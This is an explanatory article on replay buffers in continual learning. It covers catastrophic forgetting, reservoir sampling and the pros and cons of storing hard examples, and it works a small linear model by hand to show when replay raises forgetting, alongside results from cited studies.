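# Replaying Stored Hard Examples in Continual Learning: When Failure Memories Help and When They Distort Training

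## Learning in sequence, forgetting, and the replay buffer

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in sequence, with limited or no access to the earlier data. Engineers usually avoid this by gathering a dataset, shuffling it and training on all of it together. If the model later trains only on new data, it tends to quickly lose much of what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Retraining from scratch on all the data avoids this problem. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, practitioners in industry tend to retrain this way, although it takes a lot of computation.

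Replay, perhaps the most widely used alternative, trains the model again on stored or generated examples of the earlier data while it learns the new data. The store of past examples, called the buffer, is usually small, so only some examples can go into it. One option is to keep hard examples, which score high on some measure of difficulty, such as those the model got wrong. A buffer filled this way is one kind of failure memory, a store of a model's mistakes kept for later use. Agents built on language models can also keep failure memories, as written notes instead of training examples. A buffer of hard examples can protect old abilities, but it can also distort training. A very small image classifier is enough to show where both effects come from.

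### Why new data damage old abilities

Suppose a neural network reads images of handwritten digits and produces ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct digit. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The network trains first on 0s and 1s until it separates them almost perfectly, and then only on 2s and 3s.

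For any image, the gradient of the loss with respect to a digit's score is the probability the network gives that digit, minus one if the digit is the correct answer. So training on an image of a 2 pushes the score for 2 up and the other nine scores down, each in proportion to its probability. In the second phase no image is labeled 0 or 1, so every step pushes those two scores down. The easiest way to do this is to lower them for all images, and the network soon classifies even a clear 0 as a 2 or a 3. Meanwhile, the inner layers, which both pairs of digits share, are changing to separate 2 from 3, and nothing in the loss preserves the features that separated 0 from 1.

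If g_new is the gradient on the new data and g_old the gradient on the old, a step of size η on the new data changes the old loss by roughly −η (g_old · g_new). When the gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises. This increase is called interference. The earliest steps raise the old loss only slightly because g_old is close to zero just after the first phase, but the effect grows as the parameters drift away from the values that suited the old data.

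The network is large enough to learn both tasks. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, the same network learns both if the training interleaves them, so the forgetting comes from the order of the data.

### From catastrophic interference to experience replay

Researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning in a network with shared weights, but some expected the disturbance to be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that the disturbance could be severe, in an experiment recounted in French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They taught a network the 17 addition facts involving one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) and then the 17 facts involving two. Within five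 learning trials on the second set, correct answers on the first had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth trial there were none. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, and the effect in networks was called "catastrophic" because of this contrast.

Some of the forgetting was shallower than it looked. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have lost the old material entirely could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

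Rehearsal, the early name for replay, followed almost at once. Several groups mixed some of the old items in with the new ones and were already trying many rules for choosing which. French reports that all the rules reduced forgetting. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed a method for when the old items are no longer available. It feeds the trained network random inputs, records its outputs, and rehearses those made-up pairs. This works less well than rehearsing the originals, but it still reduces forgetting a good deal.

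Experience replay has a separate origin in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, tested it as one of three ways to speed up learning, alongside learning a model of the effects of actions and learning from a teacher. Lin wanted agents to learn more from experiences that were hard to obtain, rather than to prevent forgetting. The two lines of research have since merged. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, trained agents on a sequence of tasks lasting 900 million frames and compared a buffer of 450 million frames with buffers of 50 million and 5 million. The differences were minimal, and only the smallest buffer led to some catastrophic forgetting.

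### The basic replay algorithm

For a classifier the procedure is short. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, give it in a form that most later methods modify. At each training step:

1. Draw a batch of new examples from the current data.
2. Draw a batch of old examples from the buffer, in the basic version uniformly at random.
3. Compute the combined loss L = L_new + λ · L_buffer and take one gradient step on it. The replay weight λ sets how much the old examples count.
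4. Update the buffer: a storage rule decides which of the new examples go in and which old ones they displace.

Chaudhry and colleagues use ten new and ten replayed examples per step and average over all twenty, which amounts to λ = 1 and a replay ratio (the number of replayed examples per new example) of one. In the digit classifier, the second batch now contains 0s and 1s. Their gradients raise the scores for 0 and 1 again on images of those digits, and respond to any damage to the shared layers as soon as it affects the loss. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) notes that replay would be the same as training on all the data together if the buffer could hold everything.

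Replay can help even when very little data is stored. In one test, Chaudhry and colleagues divided the 100 object classes of the CIFAR-100 image set into tasks of five classes and trained on 17 of these tasks in a row, with a single pass over each. Plain training on each new task ended at an average accuracy of 40.6%. A well-known method that stores no data, and instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 41.2%. Replay with one stored image per class reached 56.2%. With 13 per class, the best variant reached 68.5%, about the same as the 68.3% of a model that had all the tasks' data available throughout. Replay added a modest amount of computation, with training taking 116 seconds instead of 87. It isn't obvious how a model can train repeatedly on one image per class without merely memorising it, and models can overfit to the buffer in other conditions.

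Difficulty can determine which examples enter the buffer in step 4, which are drawn from it in step 2, or how heavily each one counts in step 3. These interventions have different risks, even when people describe all of them as "replaying hard examples".

### Reservoir sampling

The usual storage rule, reservoir sampling, ignores difficulty. It gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, and it works without knowing the length of the stream in advance. The first M examples fill the M slots. After that, when a new example arrives after n others, the algorithm draws an integer uniformly from 0 to n. If the integer is below M, the new example overwrites the slot with that number; otherwise the algorithm discards it.

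The new example therefore enters the buffer with probability M/(n+1). It overwrites any given stored example with probability 1/(n+1), so each stored example survives with probability n/(n+1). If an earlier example had probability M/n of being in the buffer before this step, it now has probability M/n × n/(n+1) = M/(n+1), the same as the new example.

If the buffer has two slots and five examples arrive in turn, the first two both enter. The third enters with probability 2/3, and the first is still in the buffer afterward with probability 2/3. The fourth enters with probability 1/2, and the first is still there with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The fifth enters with probability 2/5, and the first is still there with probability 1/2 × 4/5 = 2/5. At the end, each of the five has a 40% chance of being in the buffer.

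Reservoir sampling gives every example an equal chance of being stored, so the share of slots held by old tasks shrinks as the stream grows. If a buffer of 200 is filled from a stream of 60,000 digit images that arrive two digits at a time, all 200 slots hold 0s and 1s after the first pair, but only about 40 do by the end. When the buffer is tiny, whole classes can vanish. With 85 slots and 85 equally common classes, one would expect about 37% of the classes to have no stored example. Chaudhry and colleagues found that, at one slot per class, reservoir sampling finished 3.5 points behind rules that reserve a slot for every class, but above roughly three slots per class it did best. Any rule for picking hard examples has to beat reservoir sampling, which is a stronger baseline than it looks.

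### Three settings and two measures

The damage from forgetting depends on what the model has to answer at test time. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings. Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs and presents the images one pair of digits at a time, can illustrate all three.

In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task identity along with the image. If each task is a pair of digits, the model only has to classify the image as one of those two, and it can keep a separate output layer for each pair. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and the model does not receive the task identity. For example, it might classify each digit as even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all the classes so far, again without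 the task identity, so by the end it must choose among all ten digits.

Van de Ven and colleagues trained the same network in each setting, once with no protection, once with a buffer of 100 images per digit, and once on all the data together. The final accuracies were:

| Setting | No replay | Replay, 100 images per digit | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
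| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 88.8% | 98.2% |

The 19.9% is about what a network would get by recognising the last two digits and failing on the other eight. Penalising changes to important weights barely helps here (20.6%), and van de Ven and colleagues explain why convincingly. A network can remember how to tell 0 from 1, and learn to tell 2 from 3, without ever being trained to tell 1 from 2. Replay provides that training by putting 1s and 2s in the same training step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also concentrate on the class-incremental setting in *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing methods, because real applications often cannot supply a task identity. Replay remains a normal precaution in this setting. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026), which studies networks that change their structure during training,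 still uses a buffer of at most 200 images on class-incremental Split MNIST to keep forgetting from dominating the results.

Two numbers usually summarise a run. Write a(i, j) for the accuracy on the test set of task j after the model has finished training on task i. Final average accuracy, after T tasks, is the mean of a(T, 1) to a(T, T). The forgetting of an earlier task j is the best accuracy the model ever had on it before the last task, minus its accuracy at the end, and the forgetting measure is the average of this over all tasks except the last. Here is an invented run with three tasks:

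| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.94 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Final average accuracy is (0.60 + 0.82 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.80. The model's best earlier accuracy on task 1 was 0.96, reached after training on task 2, which can happen when tasks are related. Its forgetting on task 1 is therefore 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. For task 2 it is 0.96 − 0.82 = 0.14. The forgetting measure is the average, (0.36 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.25. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also defines a related measure, backward transfer, which compares final accuracy on each task with accuracy just after training on that task. Here it is −0.24.

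Judging a buffer rule requires both average accuracy and the forgetting measure. A model that learns task 2 perfectly but loses task 1 completely has an average accuracy of 50%, and so does a model that keeps task 1 perfectly but never learns task 2. The forgetting measure is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second, so used alone it would rank the model that never learned the new task as better. A buffer rule that lowers forgetting may do so by interfering with learning from new data.

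### Why keep the hard examples, and why not

The argument for storing hard examples starts with their small margin. If the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.99, its weights can shift a good deal before the answer changes. At 0.55 a small shift is enough, so one would expect hard examples to be forgotten first. An easy example in the buffer also contributes almost nothing to training while it stays easy. By the gradient rule above, the gradient on the correct score has magnitude 0.01 for an image at 0.99 and 0.45 for an image at 0.55.

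Some evidence supports choosing which examples to replay. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021), a review of replay in brains and machines, describes experiments by Aljundi and colleagues that replayed the stored examples on which the next update would reduce performance most. This worked better than replaying examples at random. The review also cites a suggestion from sleep research that people replay weakly learned material more often than other material.

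An example can also be hard because its label is wrong, because it is so atypical that learning it helps with nothing else, or because it is impossible to learn, like a smudge that could be any digit. The gradient rule is the same in all these cases. If the network is 99% sure that an image shows a 0 but the image is wrongly labeled 1, the gradient on the score for 1 has a magnitude of about 0.99, larger than for any correctly labeled hard example in the previous paragraph. Storing the examples with the highest loss can make this worse. Suppose 120 of the 12,000 images in the first digit pair (1%) have wrong labels. A reservoir of 200 would hold about two of them. A buffer of the 200 images with the highest loss might hold all 120, and the network would then rehearse those errors for the rest of its training.

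Even with clean data, the advantage of storing hard examples is not obvious. Hayes and colleagues report a comparison of four ways to fill a small store. Two of them favoured hard examples, one by choosing those near the boundary between classes and the other by choosing those on which the model was most uncertain. Storing an average representation of each class did best, and random choice did nearly as well with less computation. They add that selective replay has shown promise in some small-scale settings, but that uniform sampling almost matched more complicated methods in several large-scale studies.

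Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "hard", which can mean that an example has a high loss now, that the network was slow to learn it, or that the next update is likely to make the network forget it. These definitions can pick out different examples. A neatly written 1 is easy by any measure while the network knows only 0s and 1s, but it may become one of the images in the buffer most likely to be forgotten when training on 7s begins.

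## What one replayed example does in a linear model

Suppose a buffer stores only the old example whose loss will rise most once training on the new task begins. In a linear model with three weights, replaying that example can increase forgetting rather than reduce it, even if the data contain no noise and one setting of the weights would solve every task. The model is small enough to work through by hand.

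### Training as projection

A linear model predicts w · x, the sum of the inputs x, each multiplied by its weight in w. Each task is a set of examples with numerical labels, and the loss is the squared error. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than any one task's examples can determine, so infinitely many weight vectors fit a given task exactly. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues began the study of forgetting in this setting with *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022). They assume that some weight vector w* fits all the tasks at once, as a good pedestrian detector would work in every country where it is trained.

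Gradient descent picks out one of the many exact fits. The gradient of the squared error on an example is a multiple of that example, so every step moves the weights by some combination of the current task's examples. The steps never move the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of those examples. Such directions make up the task's null space, and moving the weights along them changes none of the task's predictions. Training therefore ends at the exact fit closest to where it began:

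w_t = the w nearest to w_{t−1} that satisfies X_t w = y_t

Here the rows of X_t are the examples of task t and y_t holds their labels.

Now let e_t = w_t − w* be the error in the weights after task t. Split the previous error, e_{t−1}, into a part built from task t's examples and a part in task t's null space. After training, the model fits task t exactly, and so does w*, so their difference has a dot product of zero with every example in the task. The first part has gone. The second part is unchanged, because no step moved along it. Hence

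e_t = P_t e_{t−1}

where P_t is the projection onto the null space of task t. Training starts with all weights at zero, so e_0 = −w*, and after T tasks the error is −P_T ⋯ P_1 w*.

A projection never lengthens a vector, so no task pushes the weights further from w*. Replay adds examples to the current task, which shrinks its null space and removes more of the error e. Training with replay therefore always ends at least as close to w* as training without it from the same starting point. But the loss on an old example x is (x · e)², which depends only on the part of the error along x. Replay can shorten the error overall and still leave a larger part of it along x, which raises the loss on that example.

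### Three examples and three weights

Task 1 has two examples, x1 = (1, 0, 0) and x2 = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), both labeled 0. Task 2 has one example, x3 = (0, 0, 1), labeled 1. The weights (0, −2, 1) fit all three examples. Training starts at (0, 0, 0), which fits task 1, so training on task 1 doesn't change the weights.

Without replay, the nearest weights that give 1 on x3 are (0, 0, 1). The prediction is still 0 on x1 but is now 2/3 on x2, so the squared error summed over task 1's two examples is 4/9, about 0.44.

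If we replay x2 while training on x3, the third weight still has to be 1, which adds 2/3 to the prediction on x2. The first two weights, a and b, must therefore subtract 2/3: 2a/3 + b/3 = −2/3, or 2a + b = −2. The point on that line closest to (0, 0) is (−0.8, −0.4), so training ends at (−0.8, −0.4, 1). The error on x2 is zero, but the prediction on x1 is now −0.8, and the squared error on task 1 has grown to 0.64.

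Replaying x1 alone changes nothing, because the model already predicts 0 on it and its gradient is zero throughout. Replaying both examples forces a = 0 and b = −2, which is the exact solution.

| Replayed with x3 | Final weights | Error on x1 | Error on x2 | Task 1 total | Squared distance from w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 4 |
| x1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 4 |
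| x2 | (−0.8, −0.4, 1) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| x1 and x2 | (0, −2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replaying x2 brings the weights closer to w*, as the projection argument requires, but it also changes the first weight, the only one x1 uses. The correction cannot change the third weight, which x3 fixes, and it changes the first weight twice as much as the second because x2's first entry is twice its second. The harm requires this kind of overlap with x1. If x2 were (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), with the first two entries swapped, the new task would raise the error on x2 just as much, but replaying x2 would lower the error on task 1 from 0.44 to 0.16. For a unit-length x2 = (a, b, c) with positive entries, replay hurts exactly when a is greater than a² + b². The replay weight λ makes no difference because training continues until the model fits the new and replayed examples exactly.

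In the original example, x2 is the only old example that the new task disturbs. Its interference is 4/9 and that of x1 is zero, so a rule that picks the most disturbed example would pick x2, whose replay does harm. A rule based on the loss at the time of storage could not distinguish the two, since both had a loss of zero. Methods that retrieve the most disturbed examples have beaten random replay in experiments, so the calculation doesn't refute them. It does show that their score, interference, measures the damage to an example but not how repairing that example will affect its neighbours.

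### Longer sequences and random choices

Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* that the loss from replay can be large, and that it can occur without anyone choosing the replayed example maliciously. The paper was published in the 2026 proceedings of a conference on lifelong learning.

Their worst-case theorem uses three examples related in the same way as x1, x2 and x3. For any number of tasks T ≥ 2, in three or more dimensions, there is a sequence of tasks and a single stored example for which forgetting, the average squared error on the earlier tasks at the end of training, shrinks in proportion to 1/T without replay but stays constant with it. In this sequence, x1 appears in every task except the last, and x2 appears in only one. If the worked example is extended in this way, the average error without replay is 4/9 divided by T − 1,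 because only x2 has any error and it occurs once. Replaying x2 removes its error but gives x1 an error of 0.64 in every earlier task, so the average is 0.64 for any number of tasks. With eleven tasks, the average error is 0.044 without replay and 0.64 with it.

In the average-case theorem, the examples are random instead of maliciously chosen. Each task is a subspace, and its training examples are random draws from that subspace. The replayed examples are a random selection from the first task, and the test uses fresh draws. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues show that replay still raises expected forgetting for some pairs of tasks. The number of replayed examples can be as large as about a fifteenth of the number of input dimensions, provided the dimension is large enough but not exponentially larger than the number of replayed examples. In a separate three-dimensional construction, replaying one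 random example raises expected forgetting by at least 40%.

The reason is a hump in the forgetting curve. Suppose task 1 determines every direction in weight space except one, called u. After task 1 the whole error lies along u, with some length a. Training on task 2, with or without replay, then removes part of that error and leaves a fraction s of its squared length, or a²s. Of this remainder, a²s² still lies along u, where it has no effect on the predictions for task 1. The rest does affect them:

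forgetting = a² s (1 − s)

This quantity is zero when s = 1, because task 2 has not changed the error, and when s = 0, because no error remains. It peaks at s = 1/2. Replay can only lower s. If s starts near 1, a little replay moves s toward 1/2 and increases the quantity. Only a lot of replay moves s below 1/2, where the quantity decreases.

The worked example shows the same hump. With a² = 5, s is 0.8 without replay, 0.64 with x2 and 0 with both examples. The formula gives expected errors of 0.8, 1.15 and 0, respectively, on fresh examples from the plane containing x1 and x2, so the harm from replaying x2 alone isn't limited to the particular examples in task 1.

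Mahdaviyeh and colleagues point out a parallel with retrieval-induced forgetting in psychology, in which people who practise recalling some items in a category become more likely to forget the others. The resemblance is only suggestive, but in both cases the forgetting affects unrehearsed items from the same group.

### Conditions under which replay cannot hurt

The hump also shows when replay is safe. If training on the new task without replay would cause no forgetting, the stored examples still have zero loss when it ends, so their gradients are zero and replaying them changes nothing. Evron and colleagues showed that, for two tasks, this happens exactly when the angles between the tasks' subspaces are all either 0 or 90 degrees, so that each direction in one task is either shared with the other or perpendicular to it. Forgetting after a single pass is worst at intermediate angles.

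Replay is also safe, on average, when training on the new task alone removes at least half of the error. Then s starts at or below 1/2, and lowering it further can only reduce forgetting. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove a version of this for a random w* and two tasks whose null spaces are at least 45 degrees apart. In that case, replaying any number of examples never raises the forgetting averaged over w*.

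Once the stored examples determine everything that the old tasks determine, the model fits the old tasks exactly and forgetting is zero. Evron and colleagues prove that cycling through whole tasks repeatedly also drives forgetting to zero, even in the worst case, although a single pass over a badly ordered sequence can make the model forget almost everything. For two tasks, worst-case forgetting falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training rounds.

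Replay is therefore dangerous when the two tasks are close but not identical and the buffer holds too few examples to determine the old task. Neither condition is unusual, since buffers are small by design and a model that learns continually will often move between related tasks.

### Small networks and digit images

The theorem covers only linear models, so Mahdaviyeh and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to test whether neural networks behave the same way. They first trained a network with one hidden layer on linear tasks built like those in the theory, in 3 and in 50 dimensions. In both cases, as in the linear model, forgetting rose with the first few replayed examples and fell with more. They warn that regularisation and a small learning rate, which they did not study, could affect the pattern.

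In their second experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify handwritten digits and then learned the same digits rotated by 45 or 90 degrees. During the second task it replayed a single image from the first, weighted to count as much as all the new images in the batch combined. At 45 degrees, replaying a 4 reduced forgetting by about 3% on average, while replaying a 5 made little difference on average. Results for the 5s varied widely, and in many runs the network forgot more with the replayed 5 than without it. Replay never raised average forgetting by much in this experiment, but its effect depended heavily on the choice of image.

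The third experiment is the closest to the theory. In one sequence the network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, and replay reduced forgetting at every buffer size. In the other it learned 0 against 6 and then 1 against 7. Replaying two images caused a statistically significant increase in forgetting over 80 runs, and replay helped only with four or more images. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suggest that 0 and 6 look alike, which makes the boundary between them sensitive to which images the network replays, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

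The test also left out confusion between tasks, which is the problem replay is best at solving and the source of most of the damage in class-incremental learning. The network had four outputs, one per digit, but when testing the first task, the researchers compared only that task's two outputs. The network therefore never had to tell a 0 from a 1 in the second sequence. If it had, even two images might have helped, since Chaudhry and colleagues found large gains from one stored image per class.

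### Why other analyses find that replay helps

Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, also study linear models that fit each task exactly, and their formula looks much friendlier to replay. Take two tasks without noise, with n examples each, a model with p weights and a buffer of m examples from the first task. Let D be the squared distance between the ideal weights for the two tasks, and S the squared length of either set of ideal weights. Then the expected rise in test error on the first task is

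(n/p) · (1 + m/(p − n − m − 1)) · D − (n/(p − m)) · (1 − n/p) · S

If the tasks share a solution, D is zero and only the second term remains. It grows with m, so every added example helps. With p = 1,000, n = 100 and S = 1, forgetting is −0.090 with no buffer and −0.100 with all 100 old examples in the buffer. Negative forgetting means that training on the second task improved the model on the first. If the tasks have exactly opposite solutions, D is 4, and the same buffer raises forgetting from 0.31 to 0.35.

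Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also assume a shared solution and no noise, yet they find that replay can hurt because they make a different assumption about the inputs. Banayeeanzade and colleagues draw every input at random from all directions equally, so the expected test error on a task is the squared distance between the weights and that task's ideal weights. By the projection argument, replay can never increase that distance when the tasks share a solution. In the three-weight example, the squared distance drops from 4 to 3.2. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues let each task occupy its own part of the input space, so only the weight error in that part affects the task's test error. Replay can reduce the total weight error while increasing the portion that affects the test error. Real tasks surely have this kind of structure, since images of digits don't fill the space of possible images evenly. The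 formula that favors replay therefore rests on the less realistic assumption about inputs. The examples in which replay hurts require particular angles between tasks, and nobody has shown how common those angles are in practice.

The order of training matters too. In *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare two training schemes. The usual one mixes old and new data, while the sequential one trains on the new task first and then on the stored examples, one old task at a time. In their linear model, mixing is better when the tasks are similar and the noise is low, and the sequential scheme is better when the tasks' ideal weights lie far enough apart. Like Banayeeanzade and colleagues, they assume random inputs from all directions. They also assume that the model has never trained on the stored examples, whereas an ordinary buffer holds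 examples the model has already trained on.

In the three-weight example, training on x3 and then on x2 ends at (−4/9, −2/9, 5/9). The squared error on task 1 is then about 0.20, against 0.44 without replay and 0.64 with mixed replay. However, the error on the new example is also 0.20, whereas mixed replay fits it exactly. The weights also end further from w* than with mixing (a squared distance of 3.56 against 3.2), so mixing would look better here if error were measured by distance. Replaying x2 after x3 reduces the error on task 1, while mixing the two increases it, because the third weight is free to move again when x2 comes later.

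*Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (2024) computes when best to replay old examples while a model trains on a second task. The best schedule was highly structured, and its structure depended on how similar the tasks were.

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) studies a small two-layer network, rather than a linear model, that replays all the past data. Each example combines random noise with a signal that indicates the label. The network can classify its training examples either by learning the signal or by memorising the noise, but only the signal carries over to new examples. Ding and colleagues prove that the network can forget an earlier task even under full replay, when the noise accumulated over later tasks outweighs the earlier task's signal. The network can also improve on a task it first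 learned badly if later tasks share that task's signal.

Full replay guarantees less here than in the linear model because the linear guarantee assumes noiseless examples whose labels follow exactly from a single set of weights. Once the examples contain noise that the network can memorise, fitting the stored data perfectly no longer implies good predictions on the old task. Ding and colleagues also find that training on tasks with a strong signal first helps the weaker ones, though in their simulations this had little effect when the tasks were nearly unrelated.

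### How far this carries to deep networks

The linear results apply exactly to extremely wide deep networks whose internal features barely change during training, so that their output is nearly linear in their weights. Ordinary networks do change their features, and their training usually stops before it reaches the nearest exact fit. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) attributes the errors of replay in layered networks partly to a drift in these features, caused by the limited memory. This drift can't occur in the linear model, because its inputs never change.

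Some of the linear model's predictions also hold in larger networks. Deng and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on sequences of tasks. They mixed most old tasks in with the new data, but replayed the old task least similar to the new one afterward. On CIFAR-100 split into 5 tasks, this raised final accuracy from 68.4% with ordinary mixed replay to 69.9%. With 20 tasks, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 72.3%. The advantage also grew when they made the tasks less alike by corrupting images or labels, as the theory suggests. The model was given the task identity in these tests, which is the easiest of the three continual learning settings.

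Banayeeanzade and colleagues confirmed that a larger buffer helps a larger network less, then asked how to divide a fixed amount of memory between stored images and the network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56.6% with nearly all the memory used for images, 63.8% with all of it used for the network, and 71.9% with 60% used for images and 40% for the network.

He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, prove that more replay can make a linear model learn the new task less well, and they see the same effect in deep networks. The forgetting measure does not capture this effect. In a sequence of 20 image tasks, the error on the last task just after learning it rose from 1.01 without a buffer to 1.12 with a 10% buffer and 1.27 with a 50% buffer. They also report that forgetting in the linear model can fall and then rise as the buffer grows. In the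 simplest case, with a shared solution and no noise, that rise is partly an effect of the measure, which subtracts the error just after learning from the final error. Both errors keep falling as the buffer grows.

The evidence that replay itself harms old tasks in networks is much weaker than the theory. It comes from small networks, very small buffers and pairs of tasks that Mahdaviyeh and colleagues built or selected to look for this harm, and the effect disappeared after a handful of extra examples. They proved that such harm can occur without noise, wrong labels or overfitting, but not how often it does. It is much less likely when the buffer holds several examples from the same region as the hard one, just as x1 and x2 together repaired the harm that x2 alone had caused.

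## Overfitting, imbalance and the replay ratio

In the linear model, training continues until the weights fit every stored example exactly. A deep network with a small buffer usually ends up fitting them exactly too, because it replays each one many times. If it makes E passes over N new examples, with a replay ratio of r and a buffer of M examples, it replays each stored example about r · N · E / M times.

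With a buffer of 200, a replay ratio of one and 12,000 images in each new pair of digits, the digit classifier replays each stored image about 60 times in one pass over a new pair. Over ten passes, it replays each stored image about 600 times but sees each new image only ten times. Doubling the replay ratio doubles the repetition, and doubling the buffer halves it. Split CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, divides 50,000 small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. With 50 passes over each task and a buffer of 500, the same calculation gives 5,000 repetitions. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure for an image stored early on.

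### Memorised examples that still help

Chaudhry and colleagues, who got large gains from one stored image per class, also tested whether the network memorises those images. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then on the same digits rotated, keeping ten images from the first task, one per digit. The loss on the ten images quickly fell to nearly zero. When they trained the network on the ten images alone, it overfitted, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 40%. When they trained it on the ten images and the new task together, it always did better on the first task than without a buffer.

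They attribute this to the new data acting as a regulariser, which limits the ways the network can fit the ten images. How well this works depends on how similar the tasks are. With rotations below 20 degrees, the new task improved accuracy on the old one even without a buffer. With the largest rotations, at which an upside-down 2 may look like a 5, adding the new data lowered accuracy from 40% with the ten images alone to 30%.

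Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, explain the same facts through the shape of the loss. They measured the first task's loss along a straight line from a network's weights just after that task to its weights after it had learned a second task with replay. The loss rose steadily, with no hump. They also found no hump between two networks trained with different random buffers. Replay therefore seems to keep the network in the valley of low loss that it found for the first task, whichever images the buffer holds.

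However, the network ends up near the edge of that valley. At the start of the second task, the stored images have almost no loss and so almost no gradient, while the new images have large gradients. The weights move quickly toward a solution for the new task until the old loss has risen enough for the two gradients to balance, and then they slide along the valley wall. The stored images are a poor guide to where this wall is. At the final weights, their loss is close to zero, but the loss on the first task's test images has already risen.

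Verwimp and colleagues tested this account by taking up to 20 extra steps on the buffer alone after each task, which should move the weights back toward the middle of the valley. With 100 stored digits, final accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3%. With 1,000 it rose only from 90.2% to 91.8%, as one would expect if larger buffers overfit less. The gains on photographs were smaller, at 0.7 points on Split CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on a harder set with 100 images stored. These gains are compatible with the damage Chaudhry and colleagues saw from training on the buffer alone, because their network started from a good solution to the first task and could only move away from it, whereas here the new task had already pushed the network to the edge of the valley.

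### Raising the replay ratio

More replay for each new example should protect old tasks better, but it also repeats the stored examples more often. *A simple but strong baseline for online continual learning* (2022) measures both effects by taking several replay steps for each incoming batch. Repeated replay alone lowered accuracy on three of four image datasets, and on CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet the decline began after two steps per batch. The exception was a dataset whose tasks were only 1.12 times as large as the buffer, so the stored images covered most of the data to be remembered.

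Augmentation, which applies random crops, flips and similar changes to an image, weakens this limit because the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. It can leave a network undertrained if each new image appears only once, but it raised accuracy when combined with extra replay steps. Buzzega and colleagues point out that some earlier programs transformed an image once, stored the result and replayed it unchanged. Storing the original and transforming it afresh at every replay raised final accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 from 24.1% to 44.8% with a buffer of 200. But augmentation lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 20.3%, with a buffer of 1,000, for a method that uses the buffer to constrain gradients instead of training on it directly.

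### Many new examples, few old ones

A replay ratio of one can leave classes far from balanced. Suppose a network has learned 90 classes and ten more arrive. Half of each batch comes from the ten new classes, and the other half is spread over the 90 old ones, so each new class appears nine times as often as each old class. A replay ratio of nine would balance the classes, but it would also repeat the stored examples nine times as often for the same amount of new data.

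New images therefore push down the scores of the old classes far more often than replay pushes them back up, and the network predicts new classes too often. To counter this, Buzzega and colleagues adopted a method from earlier work. After each task, it replaces the score o of every class in that task with α·o + β and leaves the other scores unchanged. If α is 0.8 and β is −0.1, a new class with a score of 3.5 drops to 2.7 and falls below an old class with a score of 3.0. Buzzega and colleagues fit α and β on the buffer, which avoids setting aside more data, but a network that has memorised its stored images will probably show less bias on them than on new ones.

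The bias also affects the inner layers. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022) tracked the representations of old classes as a new task began. The network initially placed images of the new classes near or between the clusters of the old ones, and the loss then pushed the old clusters away within a few steps. With a large buffer the network could recover over time, but with a small one it mostly could not.

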